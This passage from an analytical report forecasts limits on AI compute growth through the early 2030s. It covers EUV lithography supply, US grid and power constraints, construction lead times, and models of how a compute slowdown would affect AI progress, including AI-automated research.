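Patel expected the world to have about 700 machines by the end of the decade. If all of them were used for AI chips, they could produce 200 GW of chips a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, about a quarter of that output.

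ASML has raised its plans since the interview. Patel expected its output to rise from 70 machines in 2026 to little more than 100 in 2030. In July, ASML (2026) announced that it would increase its capacity by 30% in 2027, from about 65 machines in 2026, and that it was studying another 30% increase for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* puts this at 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, which would pass Patel's 2030 figure two years early.

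The effect on the number of machines in use is smaller than it may seem. The next table starts from 275 machines at the end of 2025, the middle of Patel's range, and keeps deliveries at 110 after 2028.

| End of | Machines delivered that year | Machines in use | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 340 | 1.24× |
| 2027 | 85 | 425 | 1.25× |
| 2028 | 110 | 535 | 1.26× |
| 2029 | 110 | 645 | 1.21× |
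| 2030 | 110 | 755 | 1.17× |

The faster plan adds only about 8% to Patel's 700 machines by 2030, because most of those machines would have existed anyway. Customers want more machines than ASML plans to make. Euronext reports that nearly all of ASML's EUV capacity through 2027 is booked, and Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that the company is looking at ways to expand further.

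### The Europe 2031 projection

The best-known projection that includes this limit is the *Compute Forecast* (2026) from Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's future with AI. It shows growth in the world's AI compute falling from 3.4× a year historically to around 2.2× now and 1.25× by 2031, mainly because of limits on EUV lithography. It projects a total of about 370 GW in 2031, up from about 30 GW at the start of 2026.

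These rates appear to measure growth in electrical power. Computing power grows faster because chips become more energy-efficient. If efficiency improves by about 1.24× a year, today's 2.2× growth in electrical power corresponds to 2.7× growth in computing power, close to the 2.6× that Li measured. The 1.25× growth projected for 2031 corresponds to about 1.55×.

The projection descends from work by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its published forecast, by Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, splits growth in the compute stock of 2.25× a year into 1.35× from better chips and 1.65× from more of them:

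| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per unit of chip area (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip area made (in H100-sized chips) | 5.5 million | 9 million | 16 million | 25 million |
| Compute made (H100e) | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| Compute stock (H100e) | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |
| Power needed | 9 GW | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

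Dean assumed that packaging and memory would limit production until 2027. He expected capacity for each to double annually, but cut this to 1.65× because newer chips are harder to package and taller memory stacks are harder to make. He did not expect wafers to be a limit before 2028. AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's 3 and 5 nm production in 2023, so doubling every year would bring them to only about 40% by 2027. With factories expanding about 15% a year, wafer supply would then slow the growth of chip production to around 1.25× a year.

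This forecast's figures for the compute stock in 2025 and 2026 are close to the actual totals. A 3% share that doubles annually reaches 12% after two years, which is the share Epoch AI found for 2025. Dean underestimated power, forecasting 15 GW for the end of 2025 when the actual figure was about 30 GW, and TSMC is expanding faster than he assumed.

The figures for later years are much less certain. Europe 2031 attributes a total of 435 GW by 2030 to the AI Futures Project's 2025 work. If the power added each year grew only 1.25× after 2027, Dean's numbers would lead to about 220 GW, so reaching 435 GW would require faster chip production or more power-hungry chips. According to an earlier draft of Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the AI Futures Project has since lowered its 2030 figure to 300 GW. The Europe 2031 team extended that forecast to 2031 with a logistic curve, which rises steeply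 and then levels off, and got 373 GW. Their 1.25× for 2031 therefore comes partly from the shape of the curve they chose.

They did check the total against lithography. They calculate that ASML's machines could make 780–870 GW of AI chips from 2026 to 2031, or 390–430 GW if AI got half of the capacity. Going from 30 to 373 GW would take about 40% of it. What limits growth in this projection is therefore AI's share of the machines as much as their number. With Patel's 700 machines and 300 GW of AI chips already running, 2031 would look like this:

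| AI's share of EUV capacity | AI chips made in 2031 | Growth in power | Growth in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 GW | 1.20× | 1.5× |
| 37% (the projection) | 73 GW | 1.24× | 1.55× |
| 50% | 100 GW | 1.33× | 1.65× |
| 80% | 160 GW | 1.53× | 1.9× |

Even at 80%, compute would grow more slowly than today's 2.6× a year. A slowdown by 2031 is therefore much easier to defend than any specific estimate of its size.

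Enverus is more pessimistic, expecting AI chip production of 25 GW in 2030, with a range of 18–35 GW. Its figure for 2023 is less than half of what Dean's numbers imply, so Enverus probably leaves out the power used by the rest of the data centre. Including that power would roughly double the 25 GW, which is still well below the 73 GW above. Enverus expects AI's share of EUV exposures to reach only about 30% by 2030, with most growth coming from new machines. In that case, AI would leave much of its headroom unused, and growth would slow earlier.

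### Skilled people

Chip factories also need engineers and technicians who take years to train. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt (2025), in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, find that shortages of skilled people make a cumulative compute capacity of more than 10^36 FLOP by 2034 unlikely. They conclude that this makes some near-term scenarios for transformative AI less likely, though they think a large expansion of manufacturing is plausible.

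The limit of 10^36 operations is far above what the world's chips could do at the current growth rate. One H100 running for a year at its full 8-bit speed does about 6×10^22 operations. If the world's compute stock kept growing 2.6× a year from 40 million H100 equivalents in autumn 2026, all the chips together could do about 7×10^33 operations in total by the end of 2034, less than a hundredth of the limit. To pass the limit, the stock would have to grow about 5× a year for eight years. The finding is evidence against a buildout much faster than today's, but not evidence that growth must slow around 2030.

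### Ways around the limits

Higher prices should lead suppliers to add capacity, and buyers could afford them. A gigawatt of data centre capacity costs about $50 billion, by Patel's estimate, while the EUV machines needed to make its chips cost $1.2 billion. If ASML doubled its prices, the data centre would cost only 2–3% more. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines. TSMC usually stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, but it is now building more 3 nm factories. Elon Musk is building his own chip factory, Terafab, in Texas, and ASML has accounted for it in its plans.

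Suppliers have good reasons to hold back, however. A chip factory takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so its owner has to guess demand years ahead. Patel says TSMC would rather give capacity to makers of ordinary processors than to some makers of AI chips, because it considers the processor makers' demand more stable. But TSMC has become more confident, and its chairman, C.C. Wei, thinks its forecast of AI chip revenue through 2029 may be too low, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026).

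Once AI's share has stopped rising, chip production can keep growing 1.6× a year only if the number of EUV machines does too. Starting from 755 machines at the end of 2030, ASML would have to deliver about 450 more in 2031, four times what it might make in 2028. Higher prices can bring about some of this expansion, but probably not within a few years.

Reusing older equipment can raise output sooner. TSMC is already converting 5 nm lines to 3 nm and moving work between its 7, 5 and 3 nm factories. ASML's early EUV machines are slower and less precise than new ones, so not all of them will suit the newest chips. Each line can also be converted only once, so these conversions leave less room for later increases.

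A more powerful light source from ASML could raise each machine's output by about 50% by 2030, according to *Silicon Engineering Digest*, an automated news summary and a weak source. If every machine got the upgrade, that would add about 11% a year to growth over four years. This is substantial compared with factory growth of 25%, and it could delay the slowdown by a year or two.

Better designs also get more computing power out of each wafer. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin chip to be six times as fast as the H100 with 2.4 times the chip area. That is 2.5 times the speed per unit of area after three years, or about 1.35× a year, which the estimates above already include. To compensate once the share stops rising, designers would have to increase this rate to between 1.7× and 1.9× a year. They might manage that for a year or two by specialising chips for particular tasks, but it would be hard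 to sustain.

AI could also help to build the factories. The LessWrong post *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* argues that AI doing all digital office work at ten times human speed probably wouldn't speed up the growth of chip production much over a decade. In a standard economic model where labour accounts for a quarter of production costs, output is proportional to labour^0.25 × machines^0.75. Ten times as much labour with the same machines then raises output 1.8×, which is about one year of growth at the recent pace.

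To have a lasting effect, AI would also have to speed up the supply of chipmaking machines, including the physical work at ASML and its suppliers. Robots that could do this work would remove much of the limit, though they would also need time to build the first new factories. Dean's forecast is part of a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Even so, he expected AI-assisted chip design to raise computing power per unit of chip area that year only from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's.

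## Electricity, construction and longer lead times

AI chips need a data centre with a power supply before they can be used. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at the same time would take about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. To get this figure, Epoch AI multiplied each chip's rated power by the number sold, then multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. Actual consumption is lower because, according to Epoch AI, large AI data centres typically draw 60–80% of their capacity.

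By late November 2026 the total was probably 45–50 GW. The 99 large sites that Epoch AI tracks had a combined 20.4 GW. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the database's coverage at 44% of the world's AI compute. If it covers a similar share of power, the total was about 46 GW. Projecting forward from the 30 GW figure at the growth rate worked out below gives about 50 GW.

### Power grows more slowly than compute

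AI hardware does roughly 40% more computation per unit of energy each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that rate, if compute grows 2.5× a year, the power it needs grows about 1.8× a year (2.5 ÷ 1.4). Since mid-2024, the record for electric power at a single site has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3× a year, while the record for computing power has grown 3.3× a year, which again implies an efficiency gain of about 40% a year.

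Colossus 2 held the power record in late November, with 1,246 MW for its computing hardware alone. The largest planned site is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would be about 4,300 MW by then.

The next table extends the world total from 30 GW at the end of 2025, assuming data centres draw 70% of their capacity. It compares the result with the International Energy Agency's (IEA) forecast of world electricity demand. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the IEA expects demand to grow 3.6% a year and reach 33,600 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030.

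| End of | AI power capacity | Electricity used per year | Share of forecast world demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 30 GW | 180 TWh | 0.7% |
| 2026 | 54 GW | 330 TWh | 1.1% |
| 2028 | 171 GW | 1,050 TWh | 3.3% |
| 2030 | 545 GW | 3,340 TWh | 10% |
| 2032 | 1,740 GW | 10,650 TWh | 30% |

If the current trend continued, AI would add about 1,470 TWh of yearly electricity demand in 2030 alone. The IEA expects worldwide demand from all uses to grow by about 1,100 TWh a year. A shortage of power would therefore probably end the trend around 2030, even without other constraints.

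Chip production is likely to slow the trend before electricity supply does. At the AI Futures Project's lowered figure of 300 GW in 2030, the power industry would have to supply about 54 GW more each year, or about 30% of the expected growth in world electricity demand. That is a large increase, but much smaller than the trend requires.

The IEA itself expects far less. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it forecasts that data centres of all kinds will use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025, and that consumption at AI-focused sites will triple. AI sites would then use about half the total, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?*. That is roughly 475 TWh, a seventh of the figure in the table. To triple in five years, consumption must grow 1.25× a year, which would let compute grow about 1.75× a year.

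The IEA's forecast looks too low for the next few years. Consumption at AI-focused sites rose 50% in 2025, and the IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months. If AI's power capacity grew 1.8× a year, it would triple by late 2027 instead of 2030. In *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), the IEA explains that shortages of turbines, transformers, grid connections, memory and packaging hold back the near-term outlook, so its forecast depends on how much those shortages limit growth.

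### The case that power is a binding limit

Europe 2031 projects that the United States will hold just under 70% of the world's AI compute in 2031. At that share, American data centres would need about 38 GW of the 54 GW added each year.

The American grid cannot supply this on its own. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2026) forecasts that the grid will add only about 15 GW a year of firm capacity, which planners can count on when demand peaks, rising to 20 GW or more by the end of the decade. Solar farms and batteries each add over 20 GW of nominal capacity a year, but planners count only a small part of it as firm, because solar plants all stop producing at about the same time and most batteries run down within hours. Homes, factories and other users also need some of the 15 GW. The paper calculates that the grid will have no spare firm capacity by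 2027.

New gas plants will not arrive in time to change that. Ontiveros and colleagues put the wait for gas turbines and for the transformers that connect generators to the grid at three to four years, up from about 18 months. A new gas plant now takes at least four years instead of two. Finished plants must also wait for a grid connection. *Why American data centers can't plug in*, published by Works in Progress, reports that the median wait rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, and attributes the problem to a shortage of connections rather than energy.

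The electricity supply already shows signs of strain. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, buys capacity in advance through auctions. Its auction for 2027–28 fell about 6.5 GW short of its target. Some utilities have promised a data centre 500 MW for 2027, then delayed it to 2029. The research firm Gartner also thinks power now limits AI capacity, according to TechRadar's *Could data center growth halt by 2030?*. Gartner expects data centres of every kind to need 290 GW in 2030, slightly less than the AI Futures Project expects for AI alone.

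### The case that buyers can get around it

Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, concludes that American power supply will probably keep up. The argument, which Epoch AI has made since 2025, is that electricity costs little compared with chips, so a company that can pay for the chips can usually outbid others for power.

A rough calculation supports this. A gigawatt of data centre costs about $50 billion by Dylan Patel's estimate, or around $8.5 billion a year at the rate derived earlier from Google's accounts. Running at 70% of capacity, it uses about 6.1 TWh a year. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, near the low end of inflation-adjusted average American prices since 2000, that electricity costs about $0.9 billion a year. If the price doubled, the total annual cost would rise by about 10%. A year's delay would cost far more, since Ontiveros and colleagues estimate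 that a gigawatt can bring in tens of billions of dollars of revenue a year.

Many developers plan to generate their own power on site, mostly from natural gas. Ontiveros and colleagues expect such plants to supply well over half of new American data centres from 2028. Developers can get fuel cells and piston engines sooner than large turbines. They have also relaxed their reliability standards. Many of Meta's AI data centres aim for only 99% uptime and have no backup generators, which makes on-site power much cheaper.

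The IEA is more doubtful about on-site gas. It calculates that an on-site plant needs 30–70% more capacity than the data centre uses, to allow for breakdowns and sudden swings in load. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, so building on site may not be faster than waiting for the grid. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, while Ontiveros and colleagues suggest that self-powered sites could pass 40 GW by 2028. Even 27 GW, built over five years, would cover only half a year of the growth needed to reach 300 GW.

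A project in New Mexico shows that on-site power can fail to save time. Oracle planned to run a data centre there for OpenAI on its own gas turbines, but state regulators found the emissions could exceed permit limits. In April 2026 Oracle switched to cleaner fuel cells, which still needed a new gas pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators opened a full review. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) moved their estimate of first power from 2027 to 2029 in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027.

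Flexible demand could in principle make more power available than on-site gas. Grids have spare capacity except in the few hours a year when demand peaks. If data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year, the American grid could supply another 76 GW, according to Ostrovsky. Batteries can cover some of those hours, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20–25 GW of them by 2030. In March 2026 Michigan regulators approved nearly 1.4 GW of storage contracts to help power an Oracle data centre, S&P Global reports.

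Texas has begun to allow for flexible demand in its rules. A data centre with its own generators can now connect 1,000 MW of load if it never draws more than 100 MW from the grid. Ostrovsky concedes that if cutting demand were easy, data centres would already be doing it, and Ontiveros and colleagues expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow the adoption of flexible demand. Even so, it is probably the most valuable of the workarounds, because 76 GW is two years of the growth that American data centres need.

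### Why a delay differs from a ceiling

A power shortage can delay new data centres or limit how many companies can ever build, and only a limit stops growth permanently. Suppose orders for capacity grow 1.8× a year and everything arrives two years after the order. Deliveries then also grow 1.8× a year, two years behind. They slow down only while the wait is getting longer:

growth of deliveries = (growth of orders)^(1 − yearly increase in the wait)

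If the wait lengthens by half a year every year, such as from 18 months to three and a half years over four years, deliveries grow by 1.8^0.5, or about 1.34×, a year. Growth returns to 1.8× a year once the wait stops lengthening, even if it never gets shorter.

Most of the evidence points to a delay. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) finds that backlogs and permitting prevent much new generation from coming online by 2030, but that solar, wind or gas plants can meet the demand by 2035. Ontiveros and colleagues expect more new gas plants from 2028, and the IEA thinks investment to relieve the bottlenecks could raise demand above its forecast after 2030.

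But part of the current growth uses up sources that companies can tap only once:

- **Spare capacity on the grid.** S&P Global's *Navigating US data center energy demand* puts it at about 70 GW in the tightest hours, compared with 85 GW of data-centre requests by 2030. Much of it is in the wrong regions. Ontiveros and colleagues, who first subtract the reserves that grids must keep, find almost none.
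- **Idle hours at existing plants.** In Rhodium Group's scenario of high data-centre demand, gas and coal plants that already exist run more until 2030.
- **Existing plants next to data centres.** Amazon has contracted for 1,200 MW beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas, for example. This gets a data centre running sooner but adds nothing to total supply.
- **Places with quick access to power.** Developers of training sites have moved to states such as Louisiana and Mississippi, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*.

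Once spare power capacity is used up, each new gigawatt needs a new power plant or a customer willing to switch off. Power supply is therefore front-loaded too, although it has no fixed limit like the total output of the chip factories.

### Edelman and Ho's lead-time argument

Longer waits may also reduce orders. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that this would soon slow the growth of AI companies' compute.

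Edelman and Ho's argument begins with uncertainty about profits. An investor who was certain that more compute would pay off might fund a thousandfold increase at once. One economic model even implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, though they find this dubious. A mistake on that scale would be ruinous, so they expect investors to fund perhaps a tenfold increase, wait until the resulting models are on sale, and check the returns before deciding on the next step.

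The time each step takes depends on the lead time, which runs from planning a project to deploying the model. Larger projects have longer lead times because they need things that nobody has built yet:

| What the company has to do | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
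| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Upgrading a factory takes two years, of which 12–18 months are spent getting the equipment, mostly from ASML, and the rest installing it and reaching good output. A new factory takes about three years to build, plus time for permits and planning. Across the table, lead time rises by about a year for every tenfold increase in investment.

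Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2× a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, they expect that cluster around 2035.

Longer lead times delay the increase from $15 billion to $1 trillion by five years because investors have to wait at every step. The lead time itself grows by less than two years, since the increase is less than two factors of ten. Without longer lead times, the increase would take 5.3 steps of 2.2×, each lasting a year. Each step adds about a third of a year to the lead time, so the steps last about 1.2, 1.5, 1.9, 2.2 and 2.5 years, plus part of another. Together they take about ten years, which reproduces the projected date, and annual growth falls from 2.2× to about 1.3× by the end.

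The result depends heavily on the assumed increase. Edelman and Ho think it plausible that each tenfold step adds only four months, which by the same arithmetic would give a trillion-dollar cluster around 2032. They also list ways the effect could be weaker. Investors might learn to predict returns before a model is on sale, for example from better benchmarks. Companies could apply for permits before they have the money, governments could push projects through, and robots might speed up construction. The argument concerns a company's total compute, so training runs could still grow 5× a year for another year or two if the company moved chips from other work.

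### What builders have achieved since

Some data centres were built much faster than the table implies. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, while a project of that size typically took one to two years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. Meta's Hyperion is the clearest evidence against Edelman and Ho's timelines. In 2025 they expected it in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after it began. Epoch AI now expects it to be complete in 2028, with 1.6 GW for computing hardware.

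Schedules slip, usually by months. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five sites to pass 1 GW, including power for cooling, between January and July 2026. A year later, Colossus 2 and Amazon's New Carlisle site had clearly passed 1 GW and OpenAI's Abilene site was at about 1 GW, but the next largest sites were probably at 0.8–0.95 GW. Nebius, a cloud company, planned to open a 50 MW building in New Jersey in four months but took ten or eleven.

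Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis dispute a widely repeated claim that half of the American capacity due in 2026 would be late or cancelled. The claim rests on data from Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 GW that year and found only 5 GW under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW, and that most of the "late" projects were early announcements with no realistic chance of opening in 2026. Their forecasts for the end of the year had changed by less than 5% in six months. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts and so has a reason to defend them, but it also names the sites it expects to be late.

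Announcements are a poor guide to supply. Requests to connect to the Texas grid reached 410 GW in April 2026, nearly five times the state's record demand. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that data centres will use only about a quarter of the power planned for proposed sites above 100 MW.

In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. A pause of more than a year fits Edelman and Ho's description of investors building in steps. But Epoch AI also expected the record to return to its trend in late 2027 or early 2028, with Hyperion and a site at Cedar Rapids. If lead times were slowing growth as Edelman and Ho describe, the record would fall further behind the trend with each step. The return to trend is uncertain because the Cedar Rapids site, which was due to have 990,000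 H100e by mid-November 2026, was still outside the five largest later that month.

Spending is a more direct test of the lead-time argument, and so far it contradicts the argument. The arithmetic above implies that OpenAI's compute spending would grow about 2× in the first year, slightly less than before, but OpenAI planned to triple it in 2026. Lead times for turbines and transformers did get longer, as Edelman and Ho expected, but investors paid for the next step before seeing results. Companies often borrowed money to start new sites while the previous ones were still under construction.

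Overlapping projects in this way becomes riskier as they get larger. A company that approves a new chip factory at the end of 2026 must do so before anyone knows whether the data centres of 2027 and 2028 will make money. Long lead times will only postpone growth if chipmakers and power companies keep committing this early, but if they start to wait for proof of profits, growth in compute spending could fall towards the 1.3× a year implied by Edelman and Ho's argument.

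## Whether AI progress would slow along with computing power

If growth in compute falls from 2.6× a year towards 1.5× in the early 2030s, AI progress will slow only to the extent that it depends on compute. Algorithmic progress, which comes from better model designs, training data and training methods, also lets developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. A model's **effective compute** is its training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress, so a model trained with four times the compute and methods three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute.

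Estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress differ widely. Ho and colleagues found gains of about 3× a year in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) and about 6× a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated 3.5× a year in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), with a 95% confidence interval of about 2× to 37×.

The table uses the 3.5× figure to illustrate how much a compute slowdown could matter. It starts from compute growth of 3.3× a year, about the rate at which OpenAI's research and training compute grew from 2018 to 2025.

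| | Compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 3.3× a year | 3.5× a year | 11.6× a year | 2.8 years |
| Only compute slows | 1.55× | 3.5× | 5.4× | 4.1 years |
| Both slow in proportion | 1.55× | 1.6× | 2.5× | 7.7 years |

The same slowdown in hardware therefore makes AI progress take either 1.5 times or nearly three times as long. If AI speeds up algorithmic progress, AI progress might not slow.

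### The case that both slow together

Whitfill and colleagues argue for the last row. They measure progress by the **time horizon**, the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that the time horizon for software tasks at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or about 3.3× a year.

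The first of their two equations links the time horizon to effective compute:

Y = F(AC)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the multiplier from better algorithms. F can be almost any smooth function. The second equation describes where better algorithms come from:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute a company uses for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as algorithms get better. Both are positive.

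Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If a company never increases its experimental compute, A keeps rising while E does not, so the growth rate sinks towards zero. It can stay constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which requires

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving a growth rate of 3.3× a year gives 1.8× a year, the square root of 3.3. If training and experiments keep the same shares of a company's research and development (R&D) compute, the two equations combine into

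growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises 1%. Since time horizons and R&D compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, ten times the training compute would make the time horizon 2.8 times as long if the algorithms stayed the same. Ten times the R&D compute would make it 7.7 times as long, once the extra experiments had improved the algorithms.

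OpenAI's R&D compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, so the rule is easy to apply to the growth rates in earlier sections. Below, a day means 8 working hours and a month means 167.

| Growth of R&D compute | Time horizon doubles every | Time from one-day to one-month tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3× a year | 7 months | 2.5 years |
| 2.6× | 9 months | 3.2 years |
| 2.2× | 11 months | 3.9 years |
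| 1.55× | 19 months | 6.9 years |
| 1.4× | 25 months | 9.0 years |

### What the Llama and Qwen test can show

If γ is constant, then among models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two open-weight families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, and also ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does.

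The 30 data points span about four orders of magnitude of compute. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. But the largest models fell below the line. This may be because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so the ratio of training text to model size, which affects how efficiently a model uses compute, differed between models. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 94.9%.

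Some levelling off remained, and a curve that bends fitted the data even better, with an R² of 0.972. If the bend is real, each further gain takes more compute than the last, so a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI's ability to complete one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

The test supports only the first equation. It compares models with identical algorithms, so it cannot show whether better algorithms require more experiments. The historical record cannot easily show this either, because AI companies hired more researchers in the same years that they bought more chips.

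Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their second equation is open to dispute. It leaves out researchers, human or artificial, and so rules out a **software-only intelligence explosion**, in which AI improves its own algorithms at an accelerating rate with little new hardware. They say their model is accurate only if compute is the main limit on research, or only until such an explosion begins.

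Another version includes human researchers. Labour has a weight of 0.67 in algorithmic research and compute has 0.33, and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6× a year. Halving compute growth then reduces time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The result hardly changes because staff numbers grow slowly.

### The 2025 forecast against 2026

For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's 2025 projections of its own compute spending. Growth in compute stays near its old rate until about 2028 and then slows:

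| Milestone | Delay caused by the slowdown |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |

Harder milestones come later because more of the work toward them remains when the slow period begins. The 80% time horizon is always shorter than the 50% one, so more of its growth toward a given length happens at the slow rate.

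Time horizons have exceeded this forecast. In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 14.5 hours, with a wide uncertainty range of 6 to 98 hours because the test contained few tasks that long. OpenAI's GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and doubling every seven months would have raised that to only about 4 hours by February. The February estimate was about a year ahead of that trend, and even the low end of its range was above it.

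Later models are even harder to place on this scale. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in November 2026 that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

Starting from 14.5-hour tasks and doubling every seven months, as before, AI would reach one-month tasks in early 2028, before the forecast slow period begins. With this head start, the four-year delay would mostly disappear for one-month tasks and affect longer tasks instead. Going from one-month to one-year tasks would take about two years at the old rate, but nearly six if R&D compute grows 1.55× a year.

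The spending projections are out of date too. In 2025, OpenAI expected to spend about $350 billion on computing through 2030, according to The Information. If its spending kept tripling each year from the $50 billion planned for 2026, its cumulative spending would pass $350 billion during 2028. The chip and investment limits in earlier sections are now a better guide to when growth will slow than OpenAI's old budget, and they put the slowdown closer to 2030. These changes don't affect the proportional rule, but the dates Whitfill and colleagues derived from it are probably too late.

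### What changes if AI does the research

The other view is based on the role of researchers, which the second equation leaves out. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that once AI can do AI research, better algorithms also increase the supply of researchers. A company can run more copies of a more efficient model on the same chips, and each copy of a more capable model is more useful. Those copies then improve the algorithms further.

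Whether this process speeds up or dies out depends on how much harder new ideas become to find. Each round of improvement is faster than the one before if doubling the research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, and slower if efficiency less than doubles. Eth and Davidson found the evidence uncertain but thought acceleration was quite possible.

AI researchers still need chips to run their experiments, but Davidson argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that they could get more out of each experiment by choosing experiments better, testing ideas on smaller models and stopping unpromising runs early. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for an experiment at a given level of capability. He points out that frontier training runs grew so fast that companies could run fewer experiments near that scale,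 yet algorithmic progress did not visibly slow.

Progress can hold up fairly well on slower hardware even without an explosion. Take the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes labour, and let compute growth fall from 3.3× to 1.55× a year:

| Who does the research | Pace of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Human staff growing 1.6× a year | 47% |
| AI, running on compute that grows 1.55× a year | 85% |
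| AI, with capacity to run agents growing 2.7× a year | 138% |

In the last two rows, AI does all the research, and research labour grows with both the computing capacity available to run it and the efficiency of the algorithms. With human staff, research labour would have to grow about 7.6× a year to keep progress at its old pace. No company could hire that fast, but the supply of AI labour might grow that quickly. At these parameter values, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency leads to only 0.64 of a further doubling, so there is no explosion, but AI research still offsets most of the loss.

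The last row assumes that capacity to run agents keeps outgrowing computing capacity by the ratio Epoch AI found for the latest year (4.6 ÷ 2.6, or 1.77). Multiplying 1.77 by 1.55 gives 2.7. If that gap persisted, a slowly growing stock of chips could still support a fast-growing number of AI agents. But the gap comes partly from memory speeds catching up with calculation speeds, which may not continue for long. Companies also have to share their capacity to run agents with their customers.

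The calculation is also optimistic in assuming that AI can do every part of research and that plentiful labour can always compensate to some extent for scarce compute. The main disagreement is over how far labour can substitute for compute in practice.

### Progress without much larger training runs

Kaplan has said that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. This is credible because most of Anthropic's 2026 models came from small training runs, which imply that training compute had grown at most 1.5× a year since GPT-4. Models became far more capable over that period even though compute grew about as slowly as pessimists expect it to in the 2030s.

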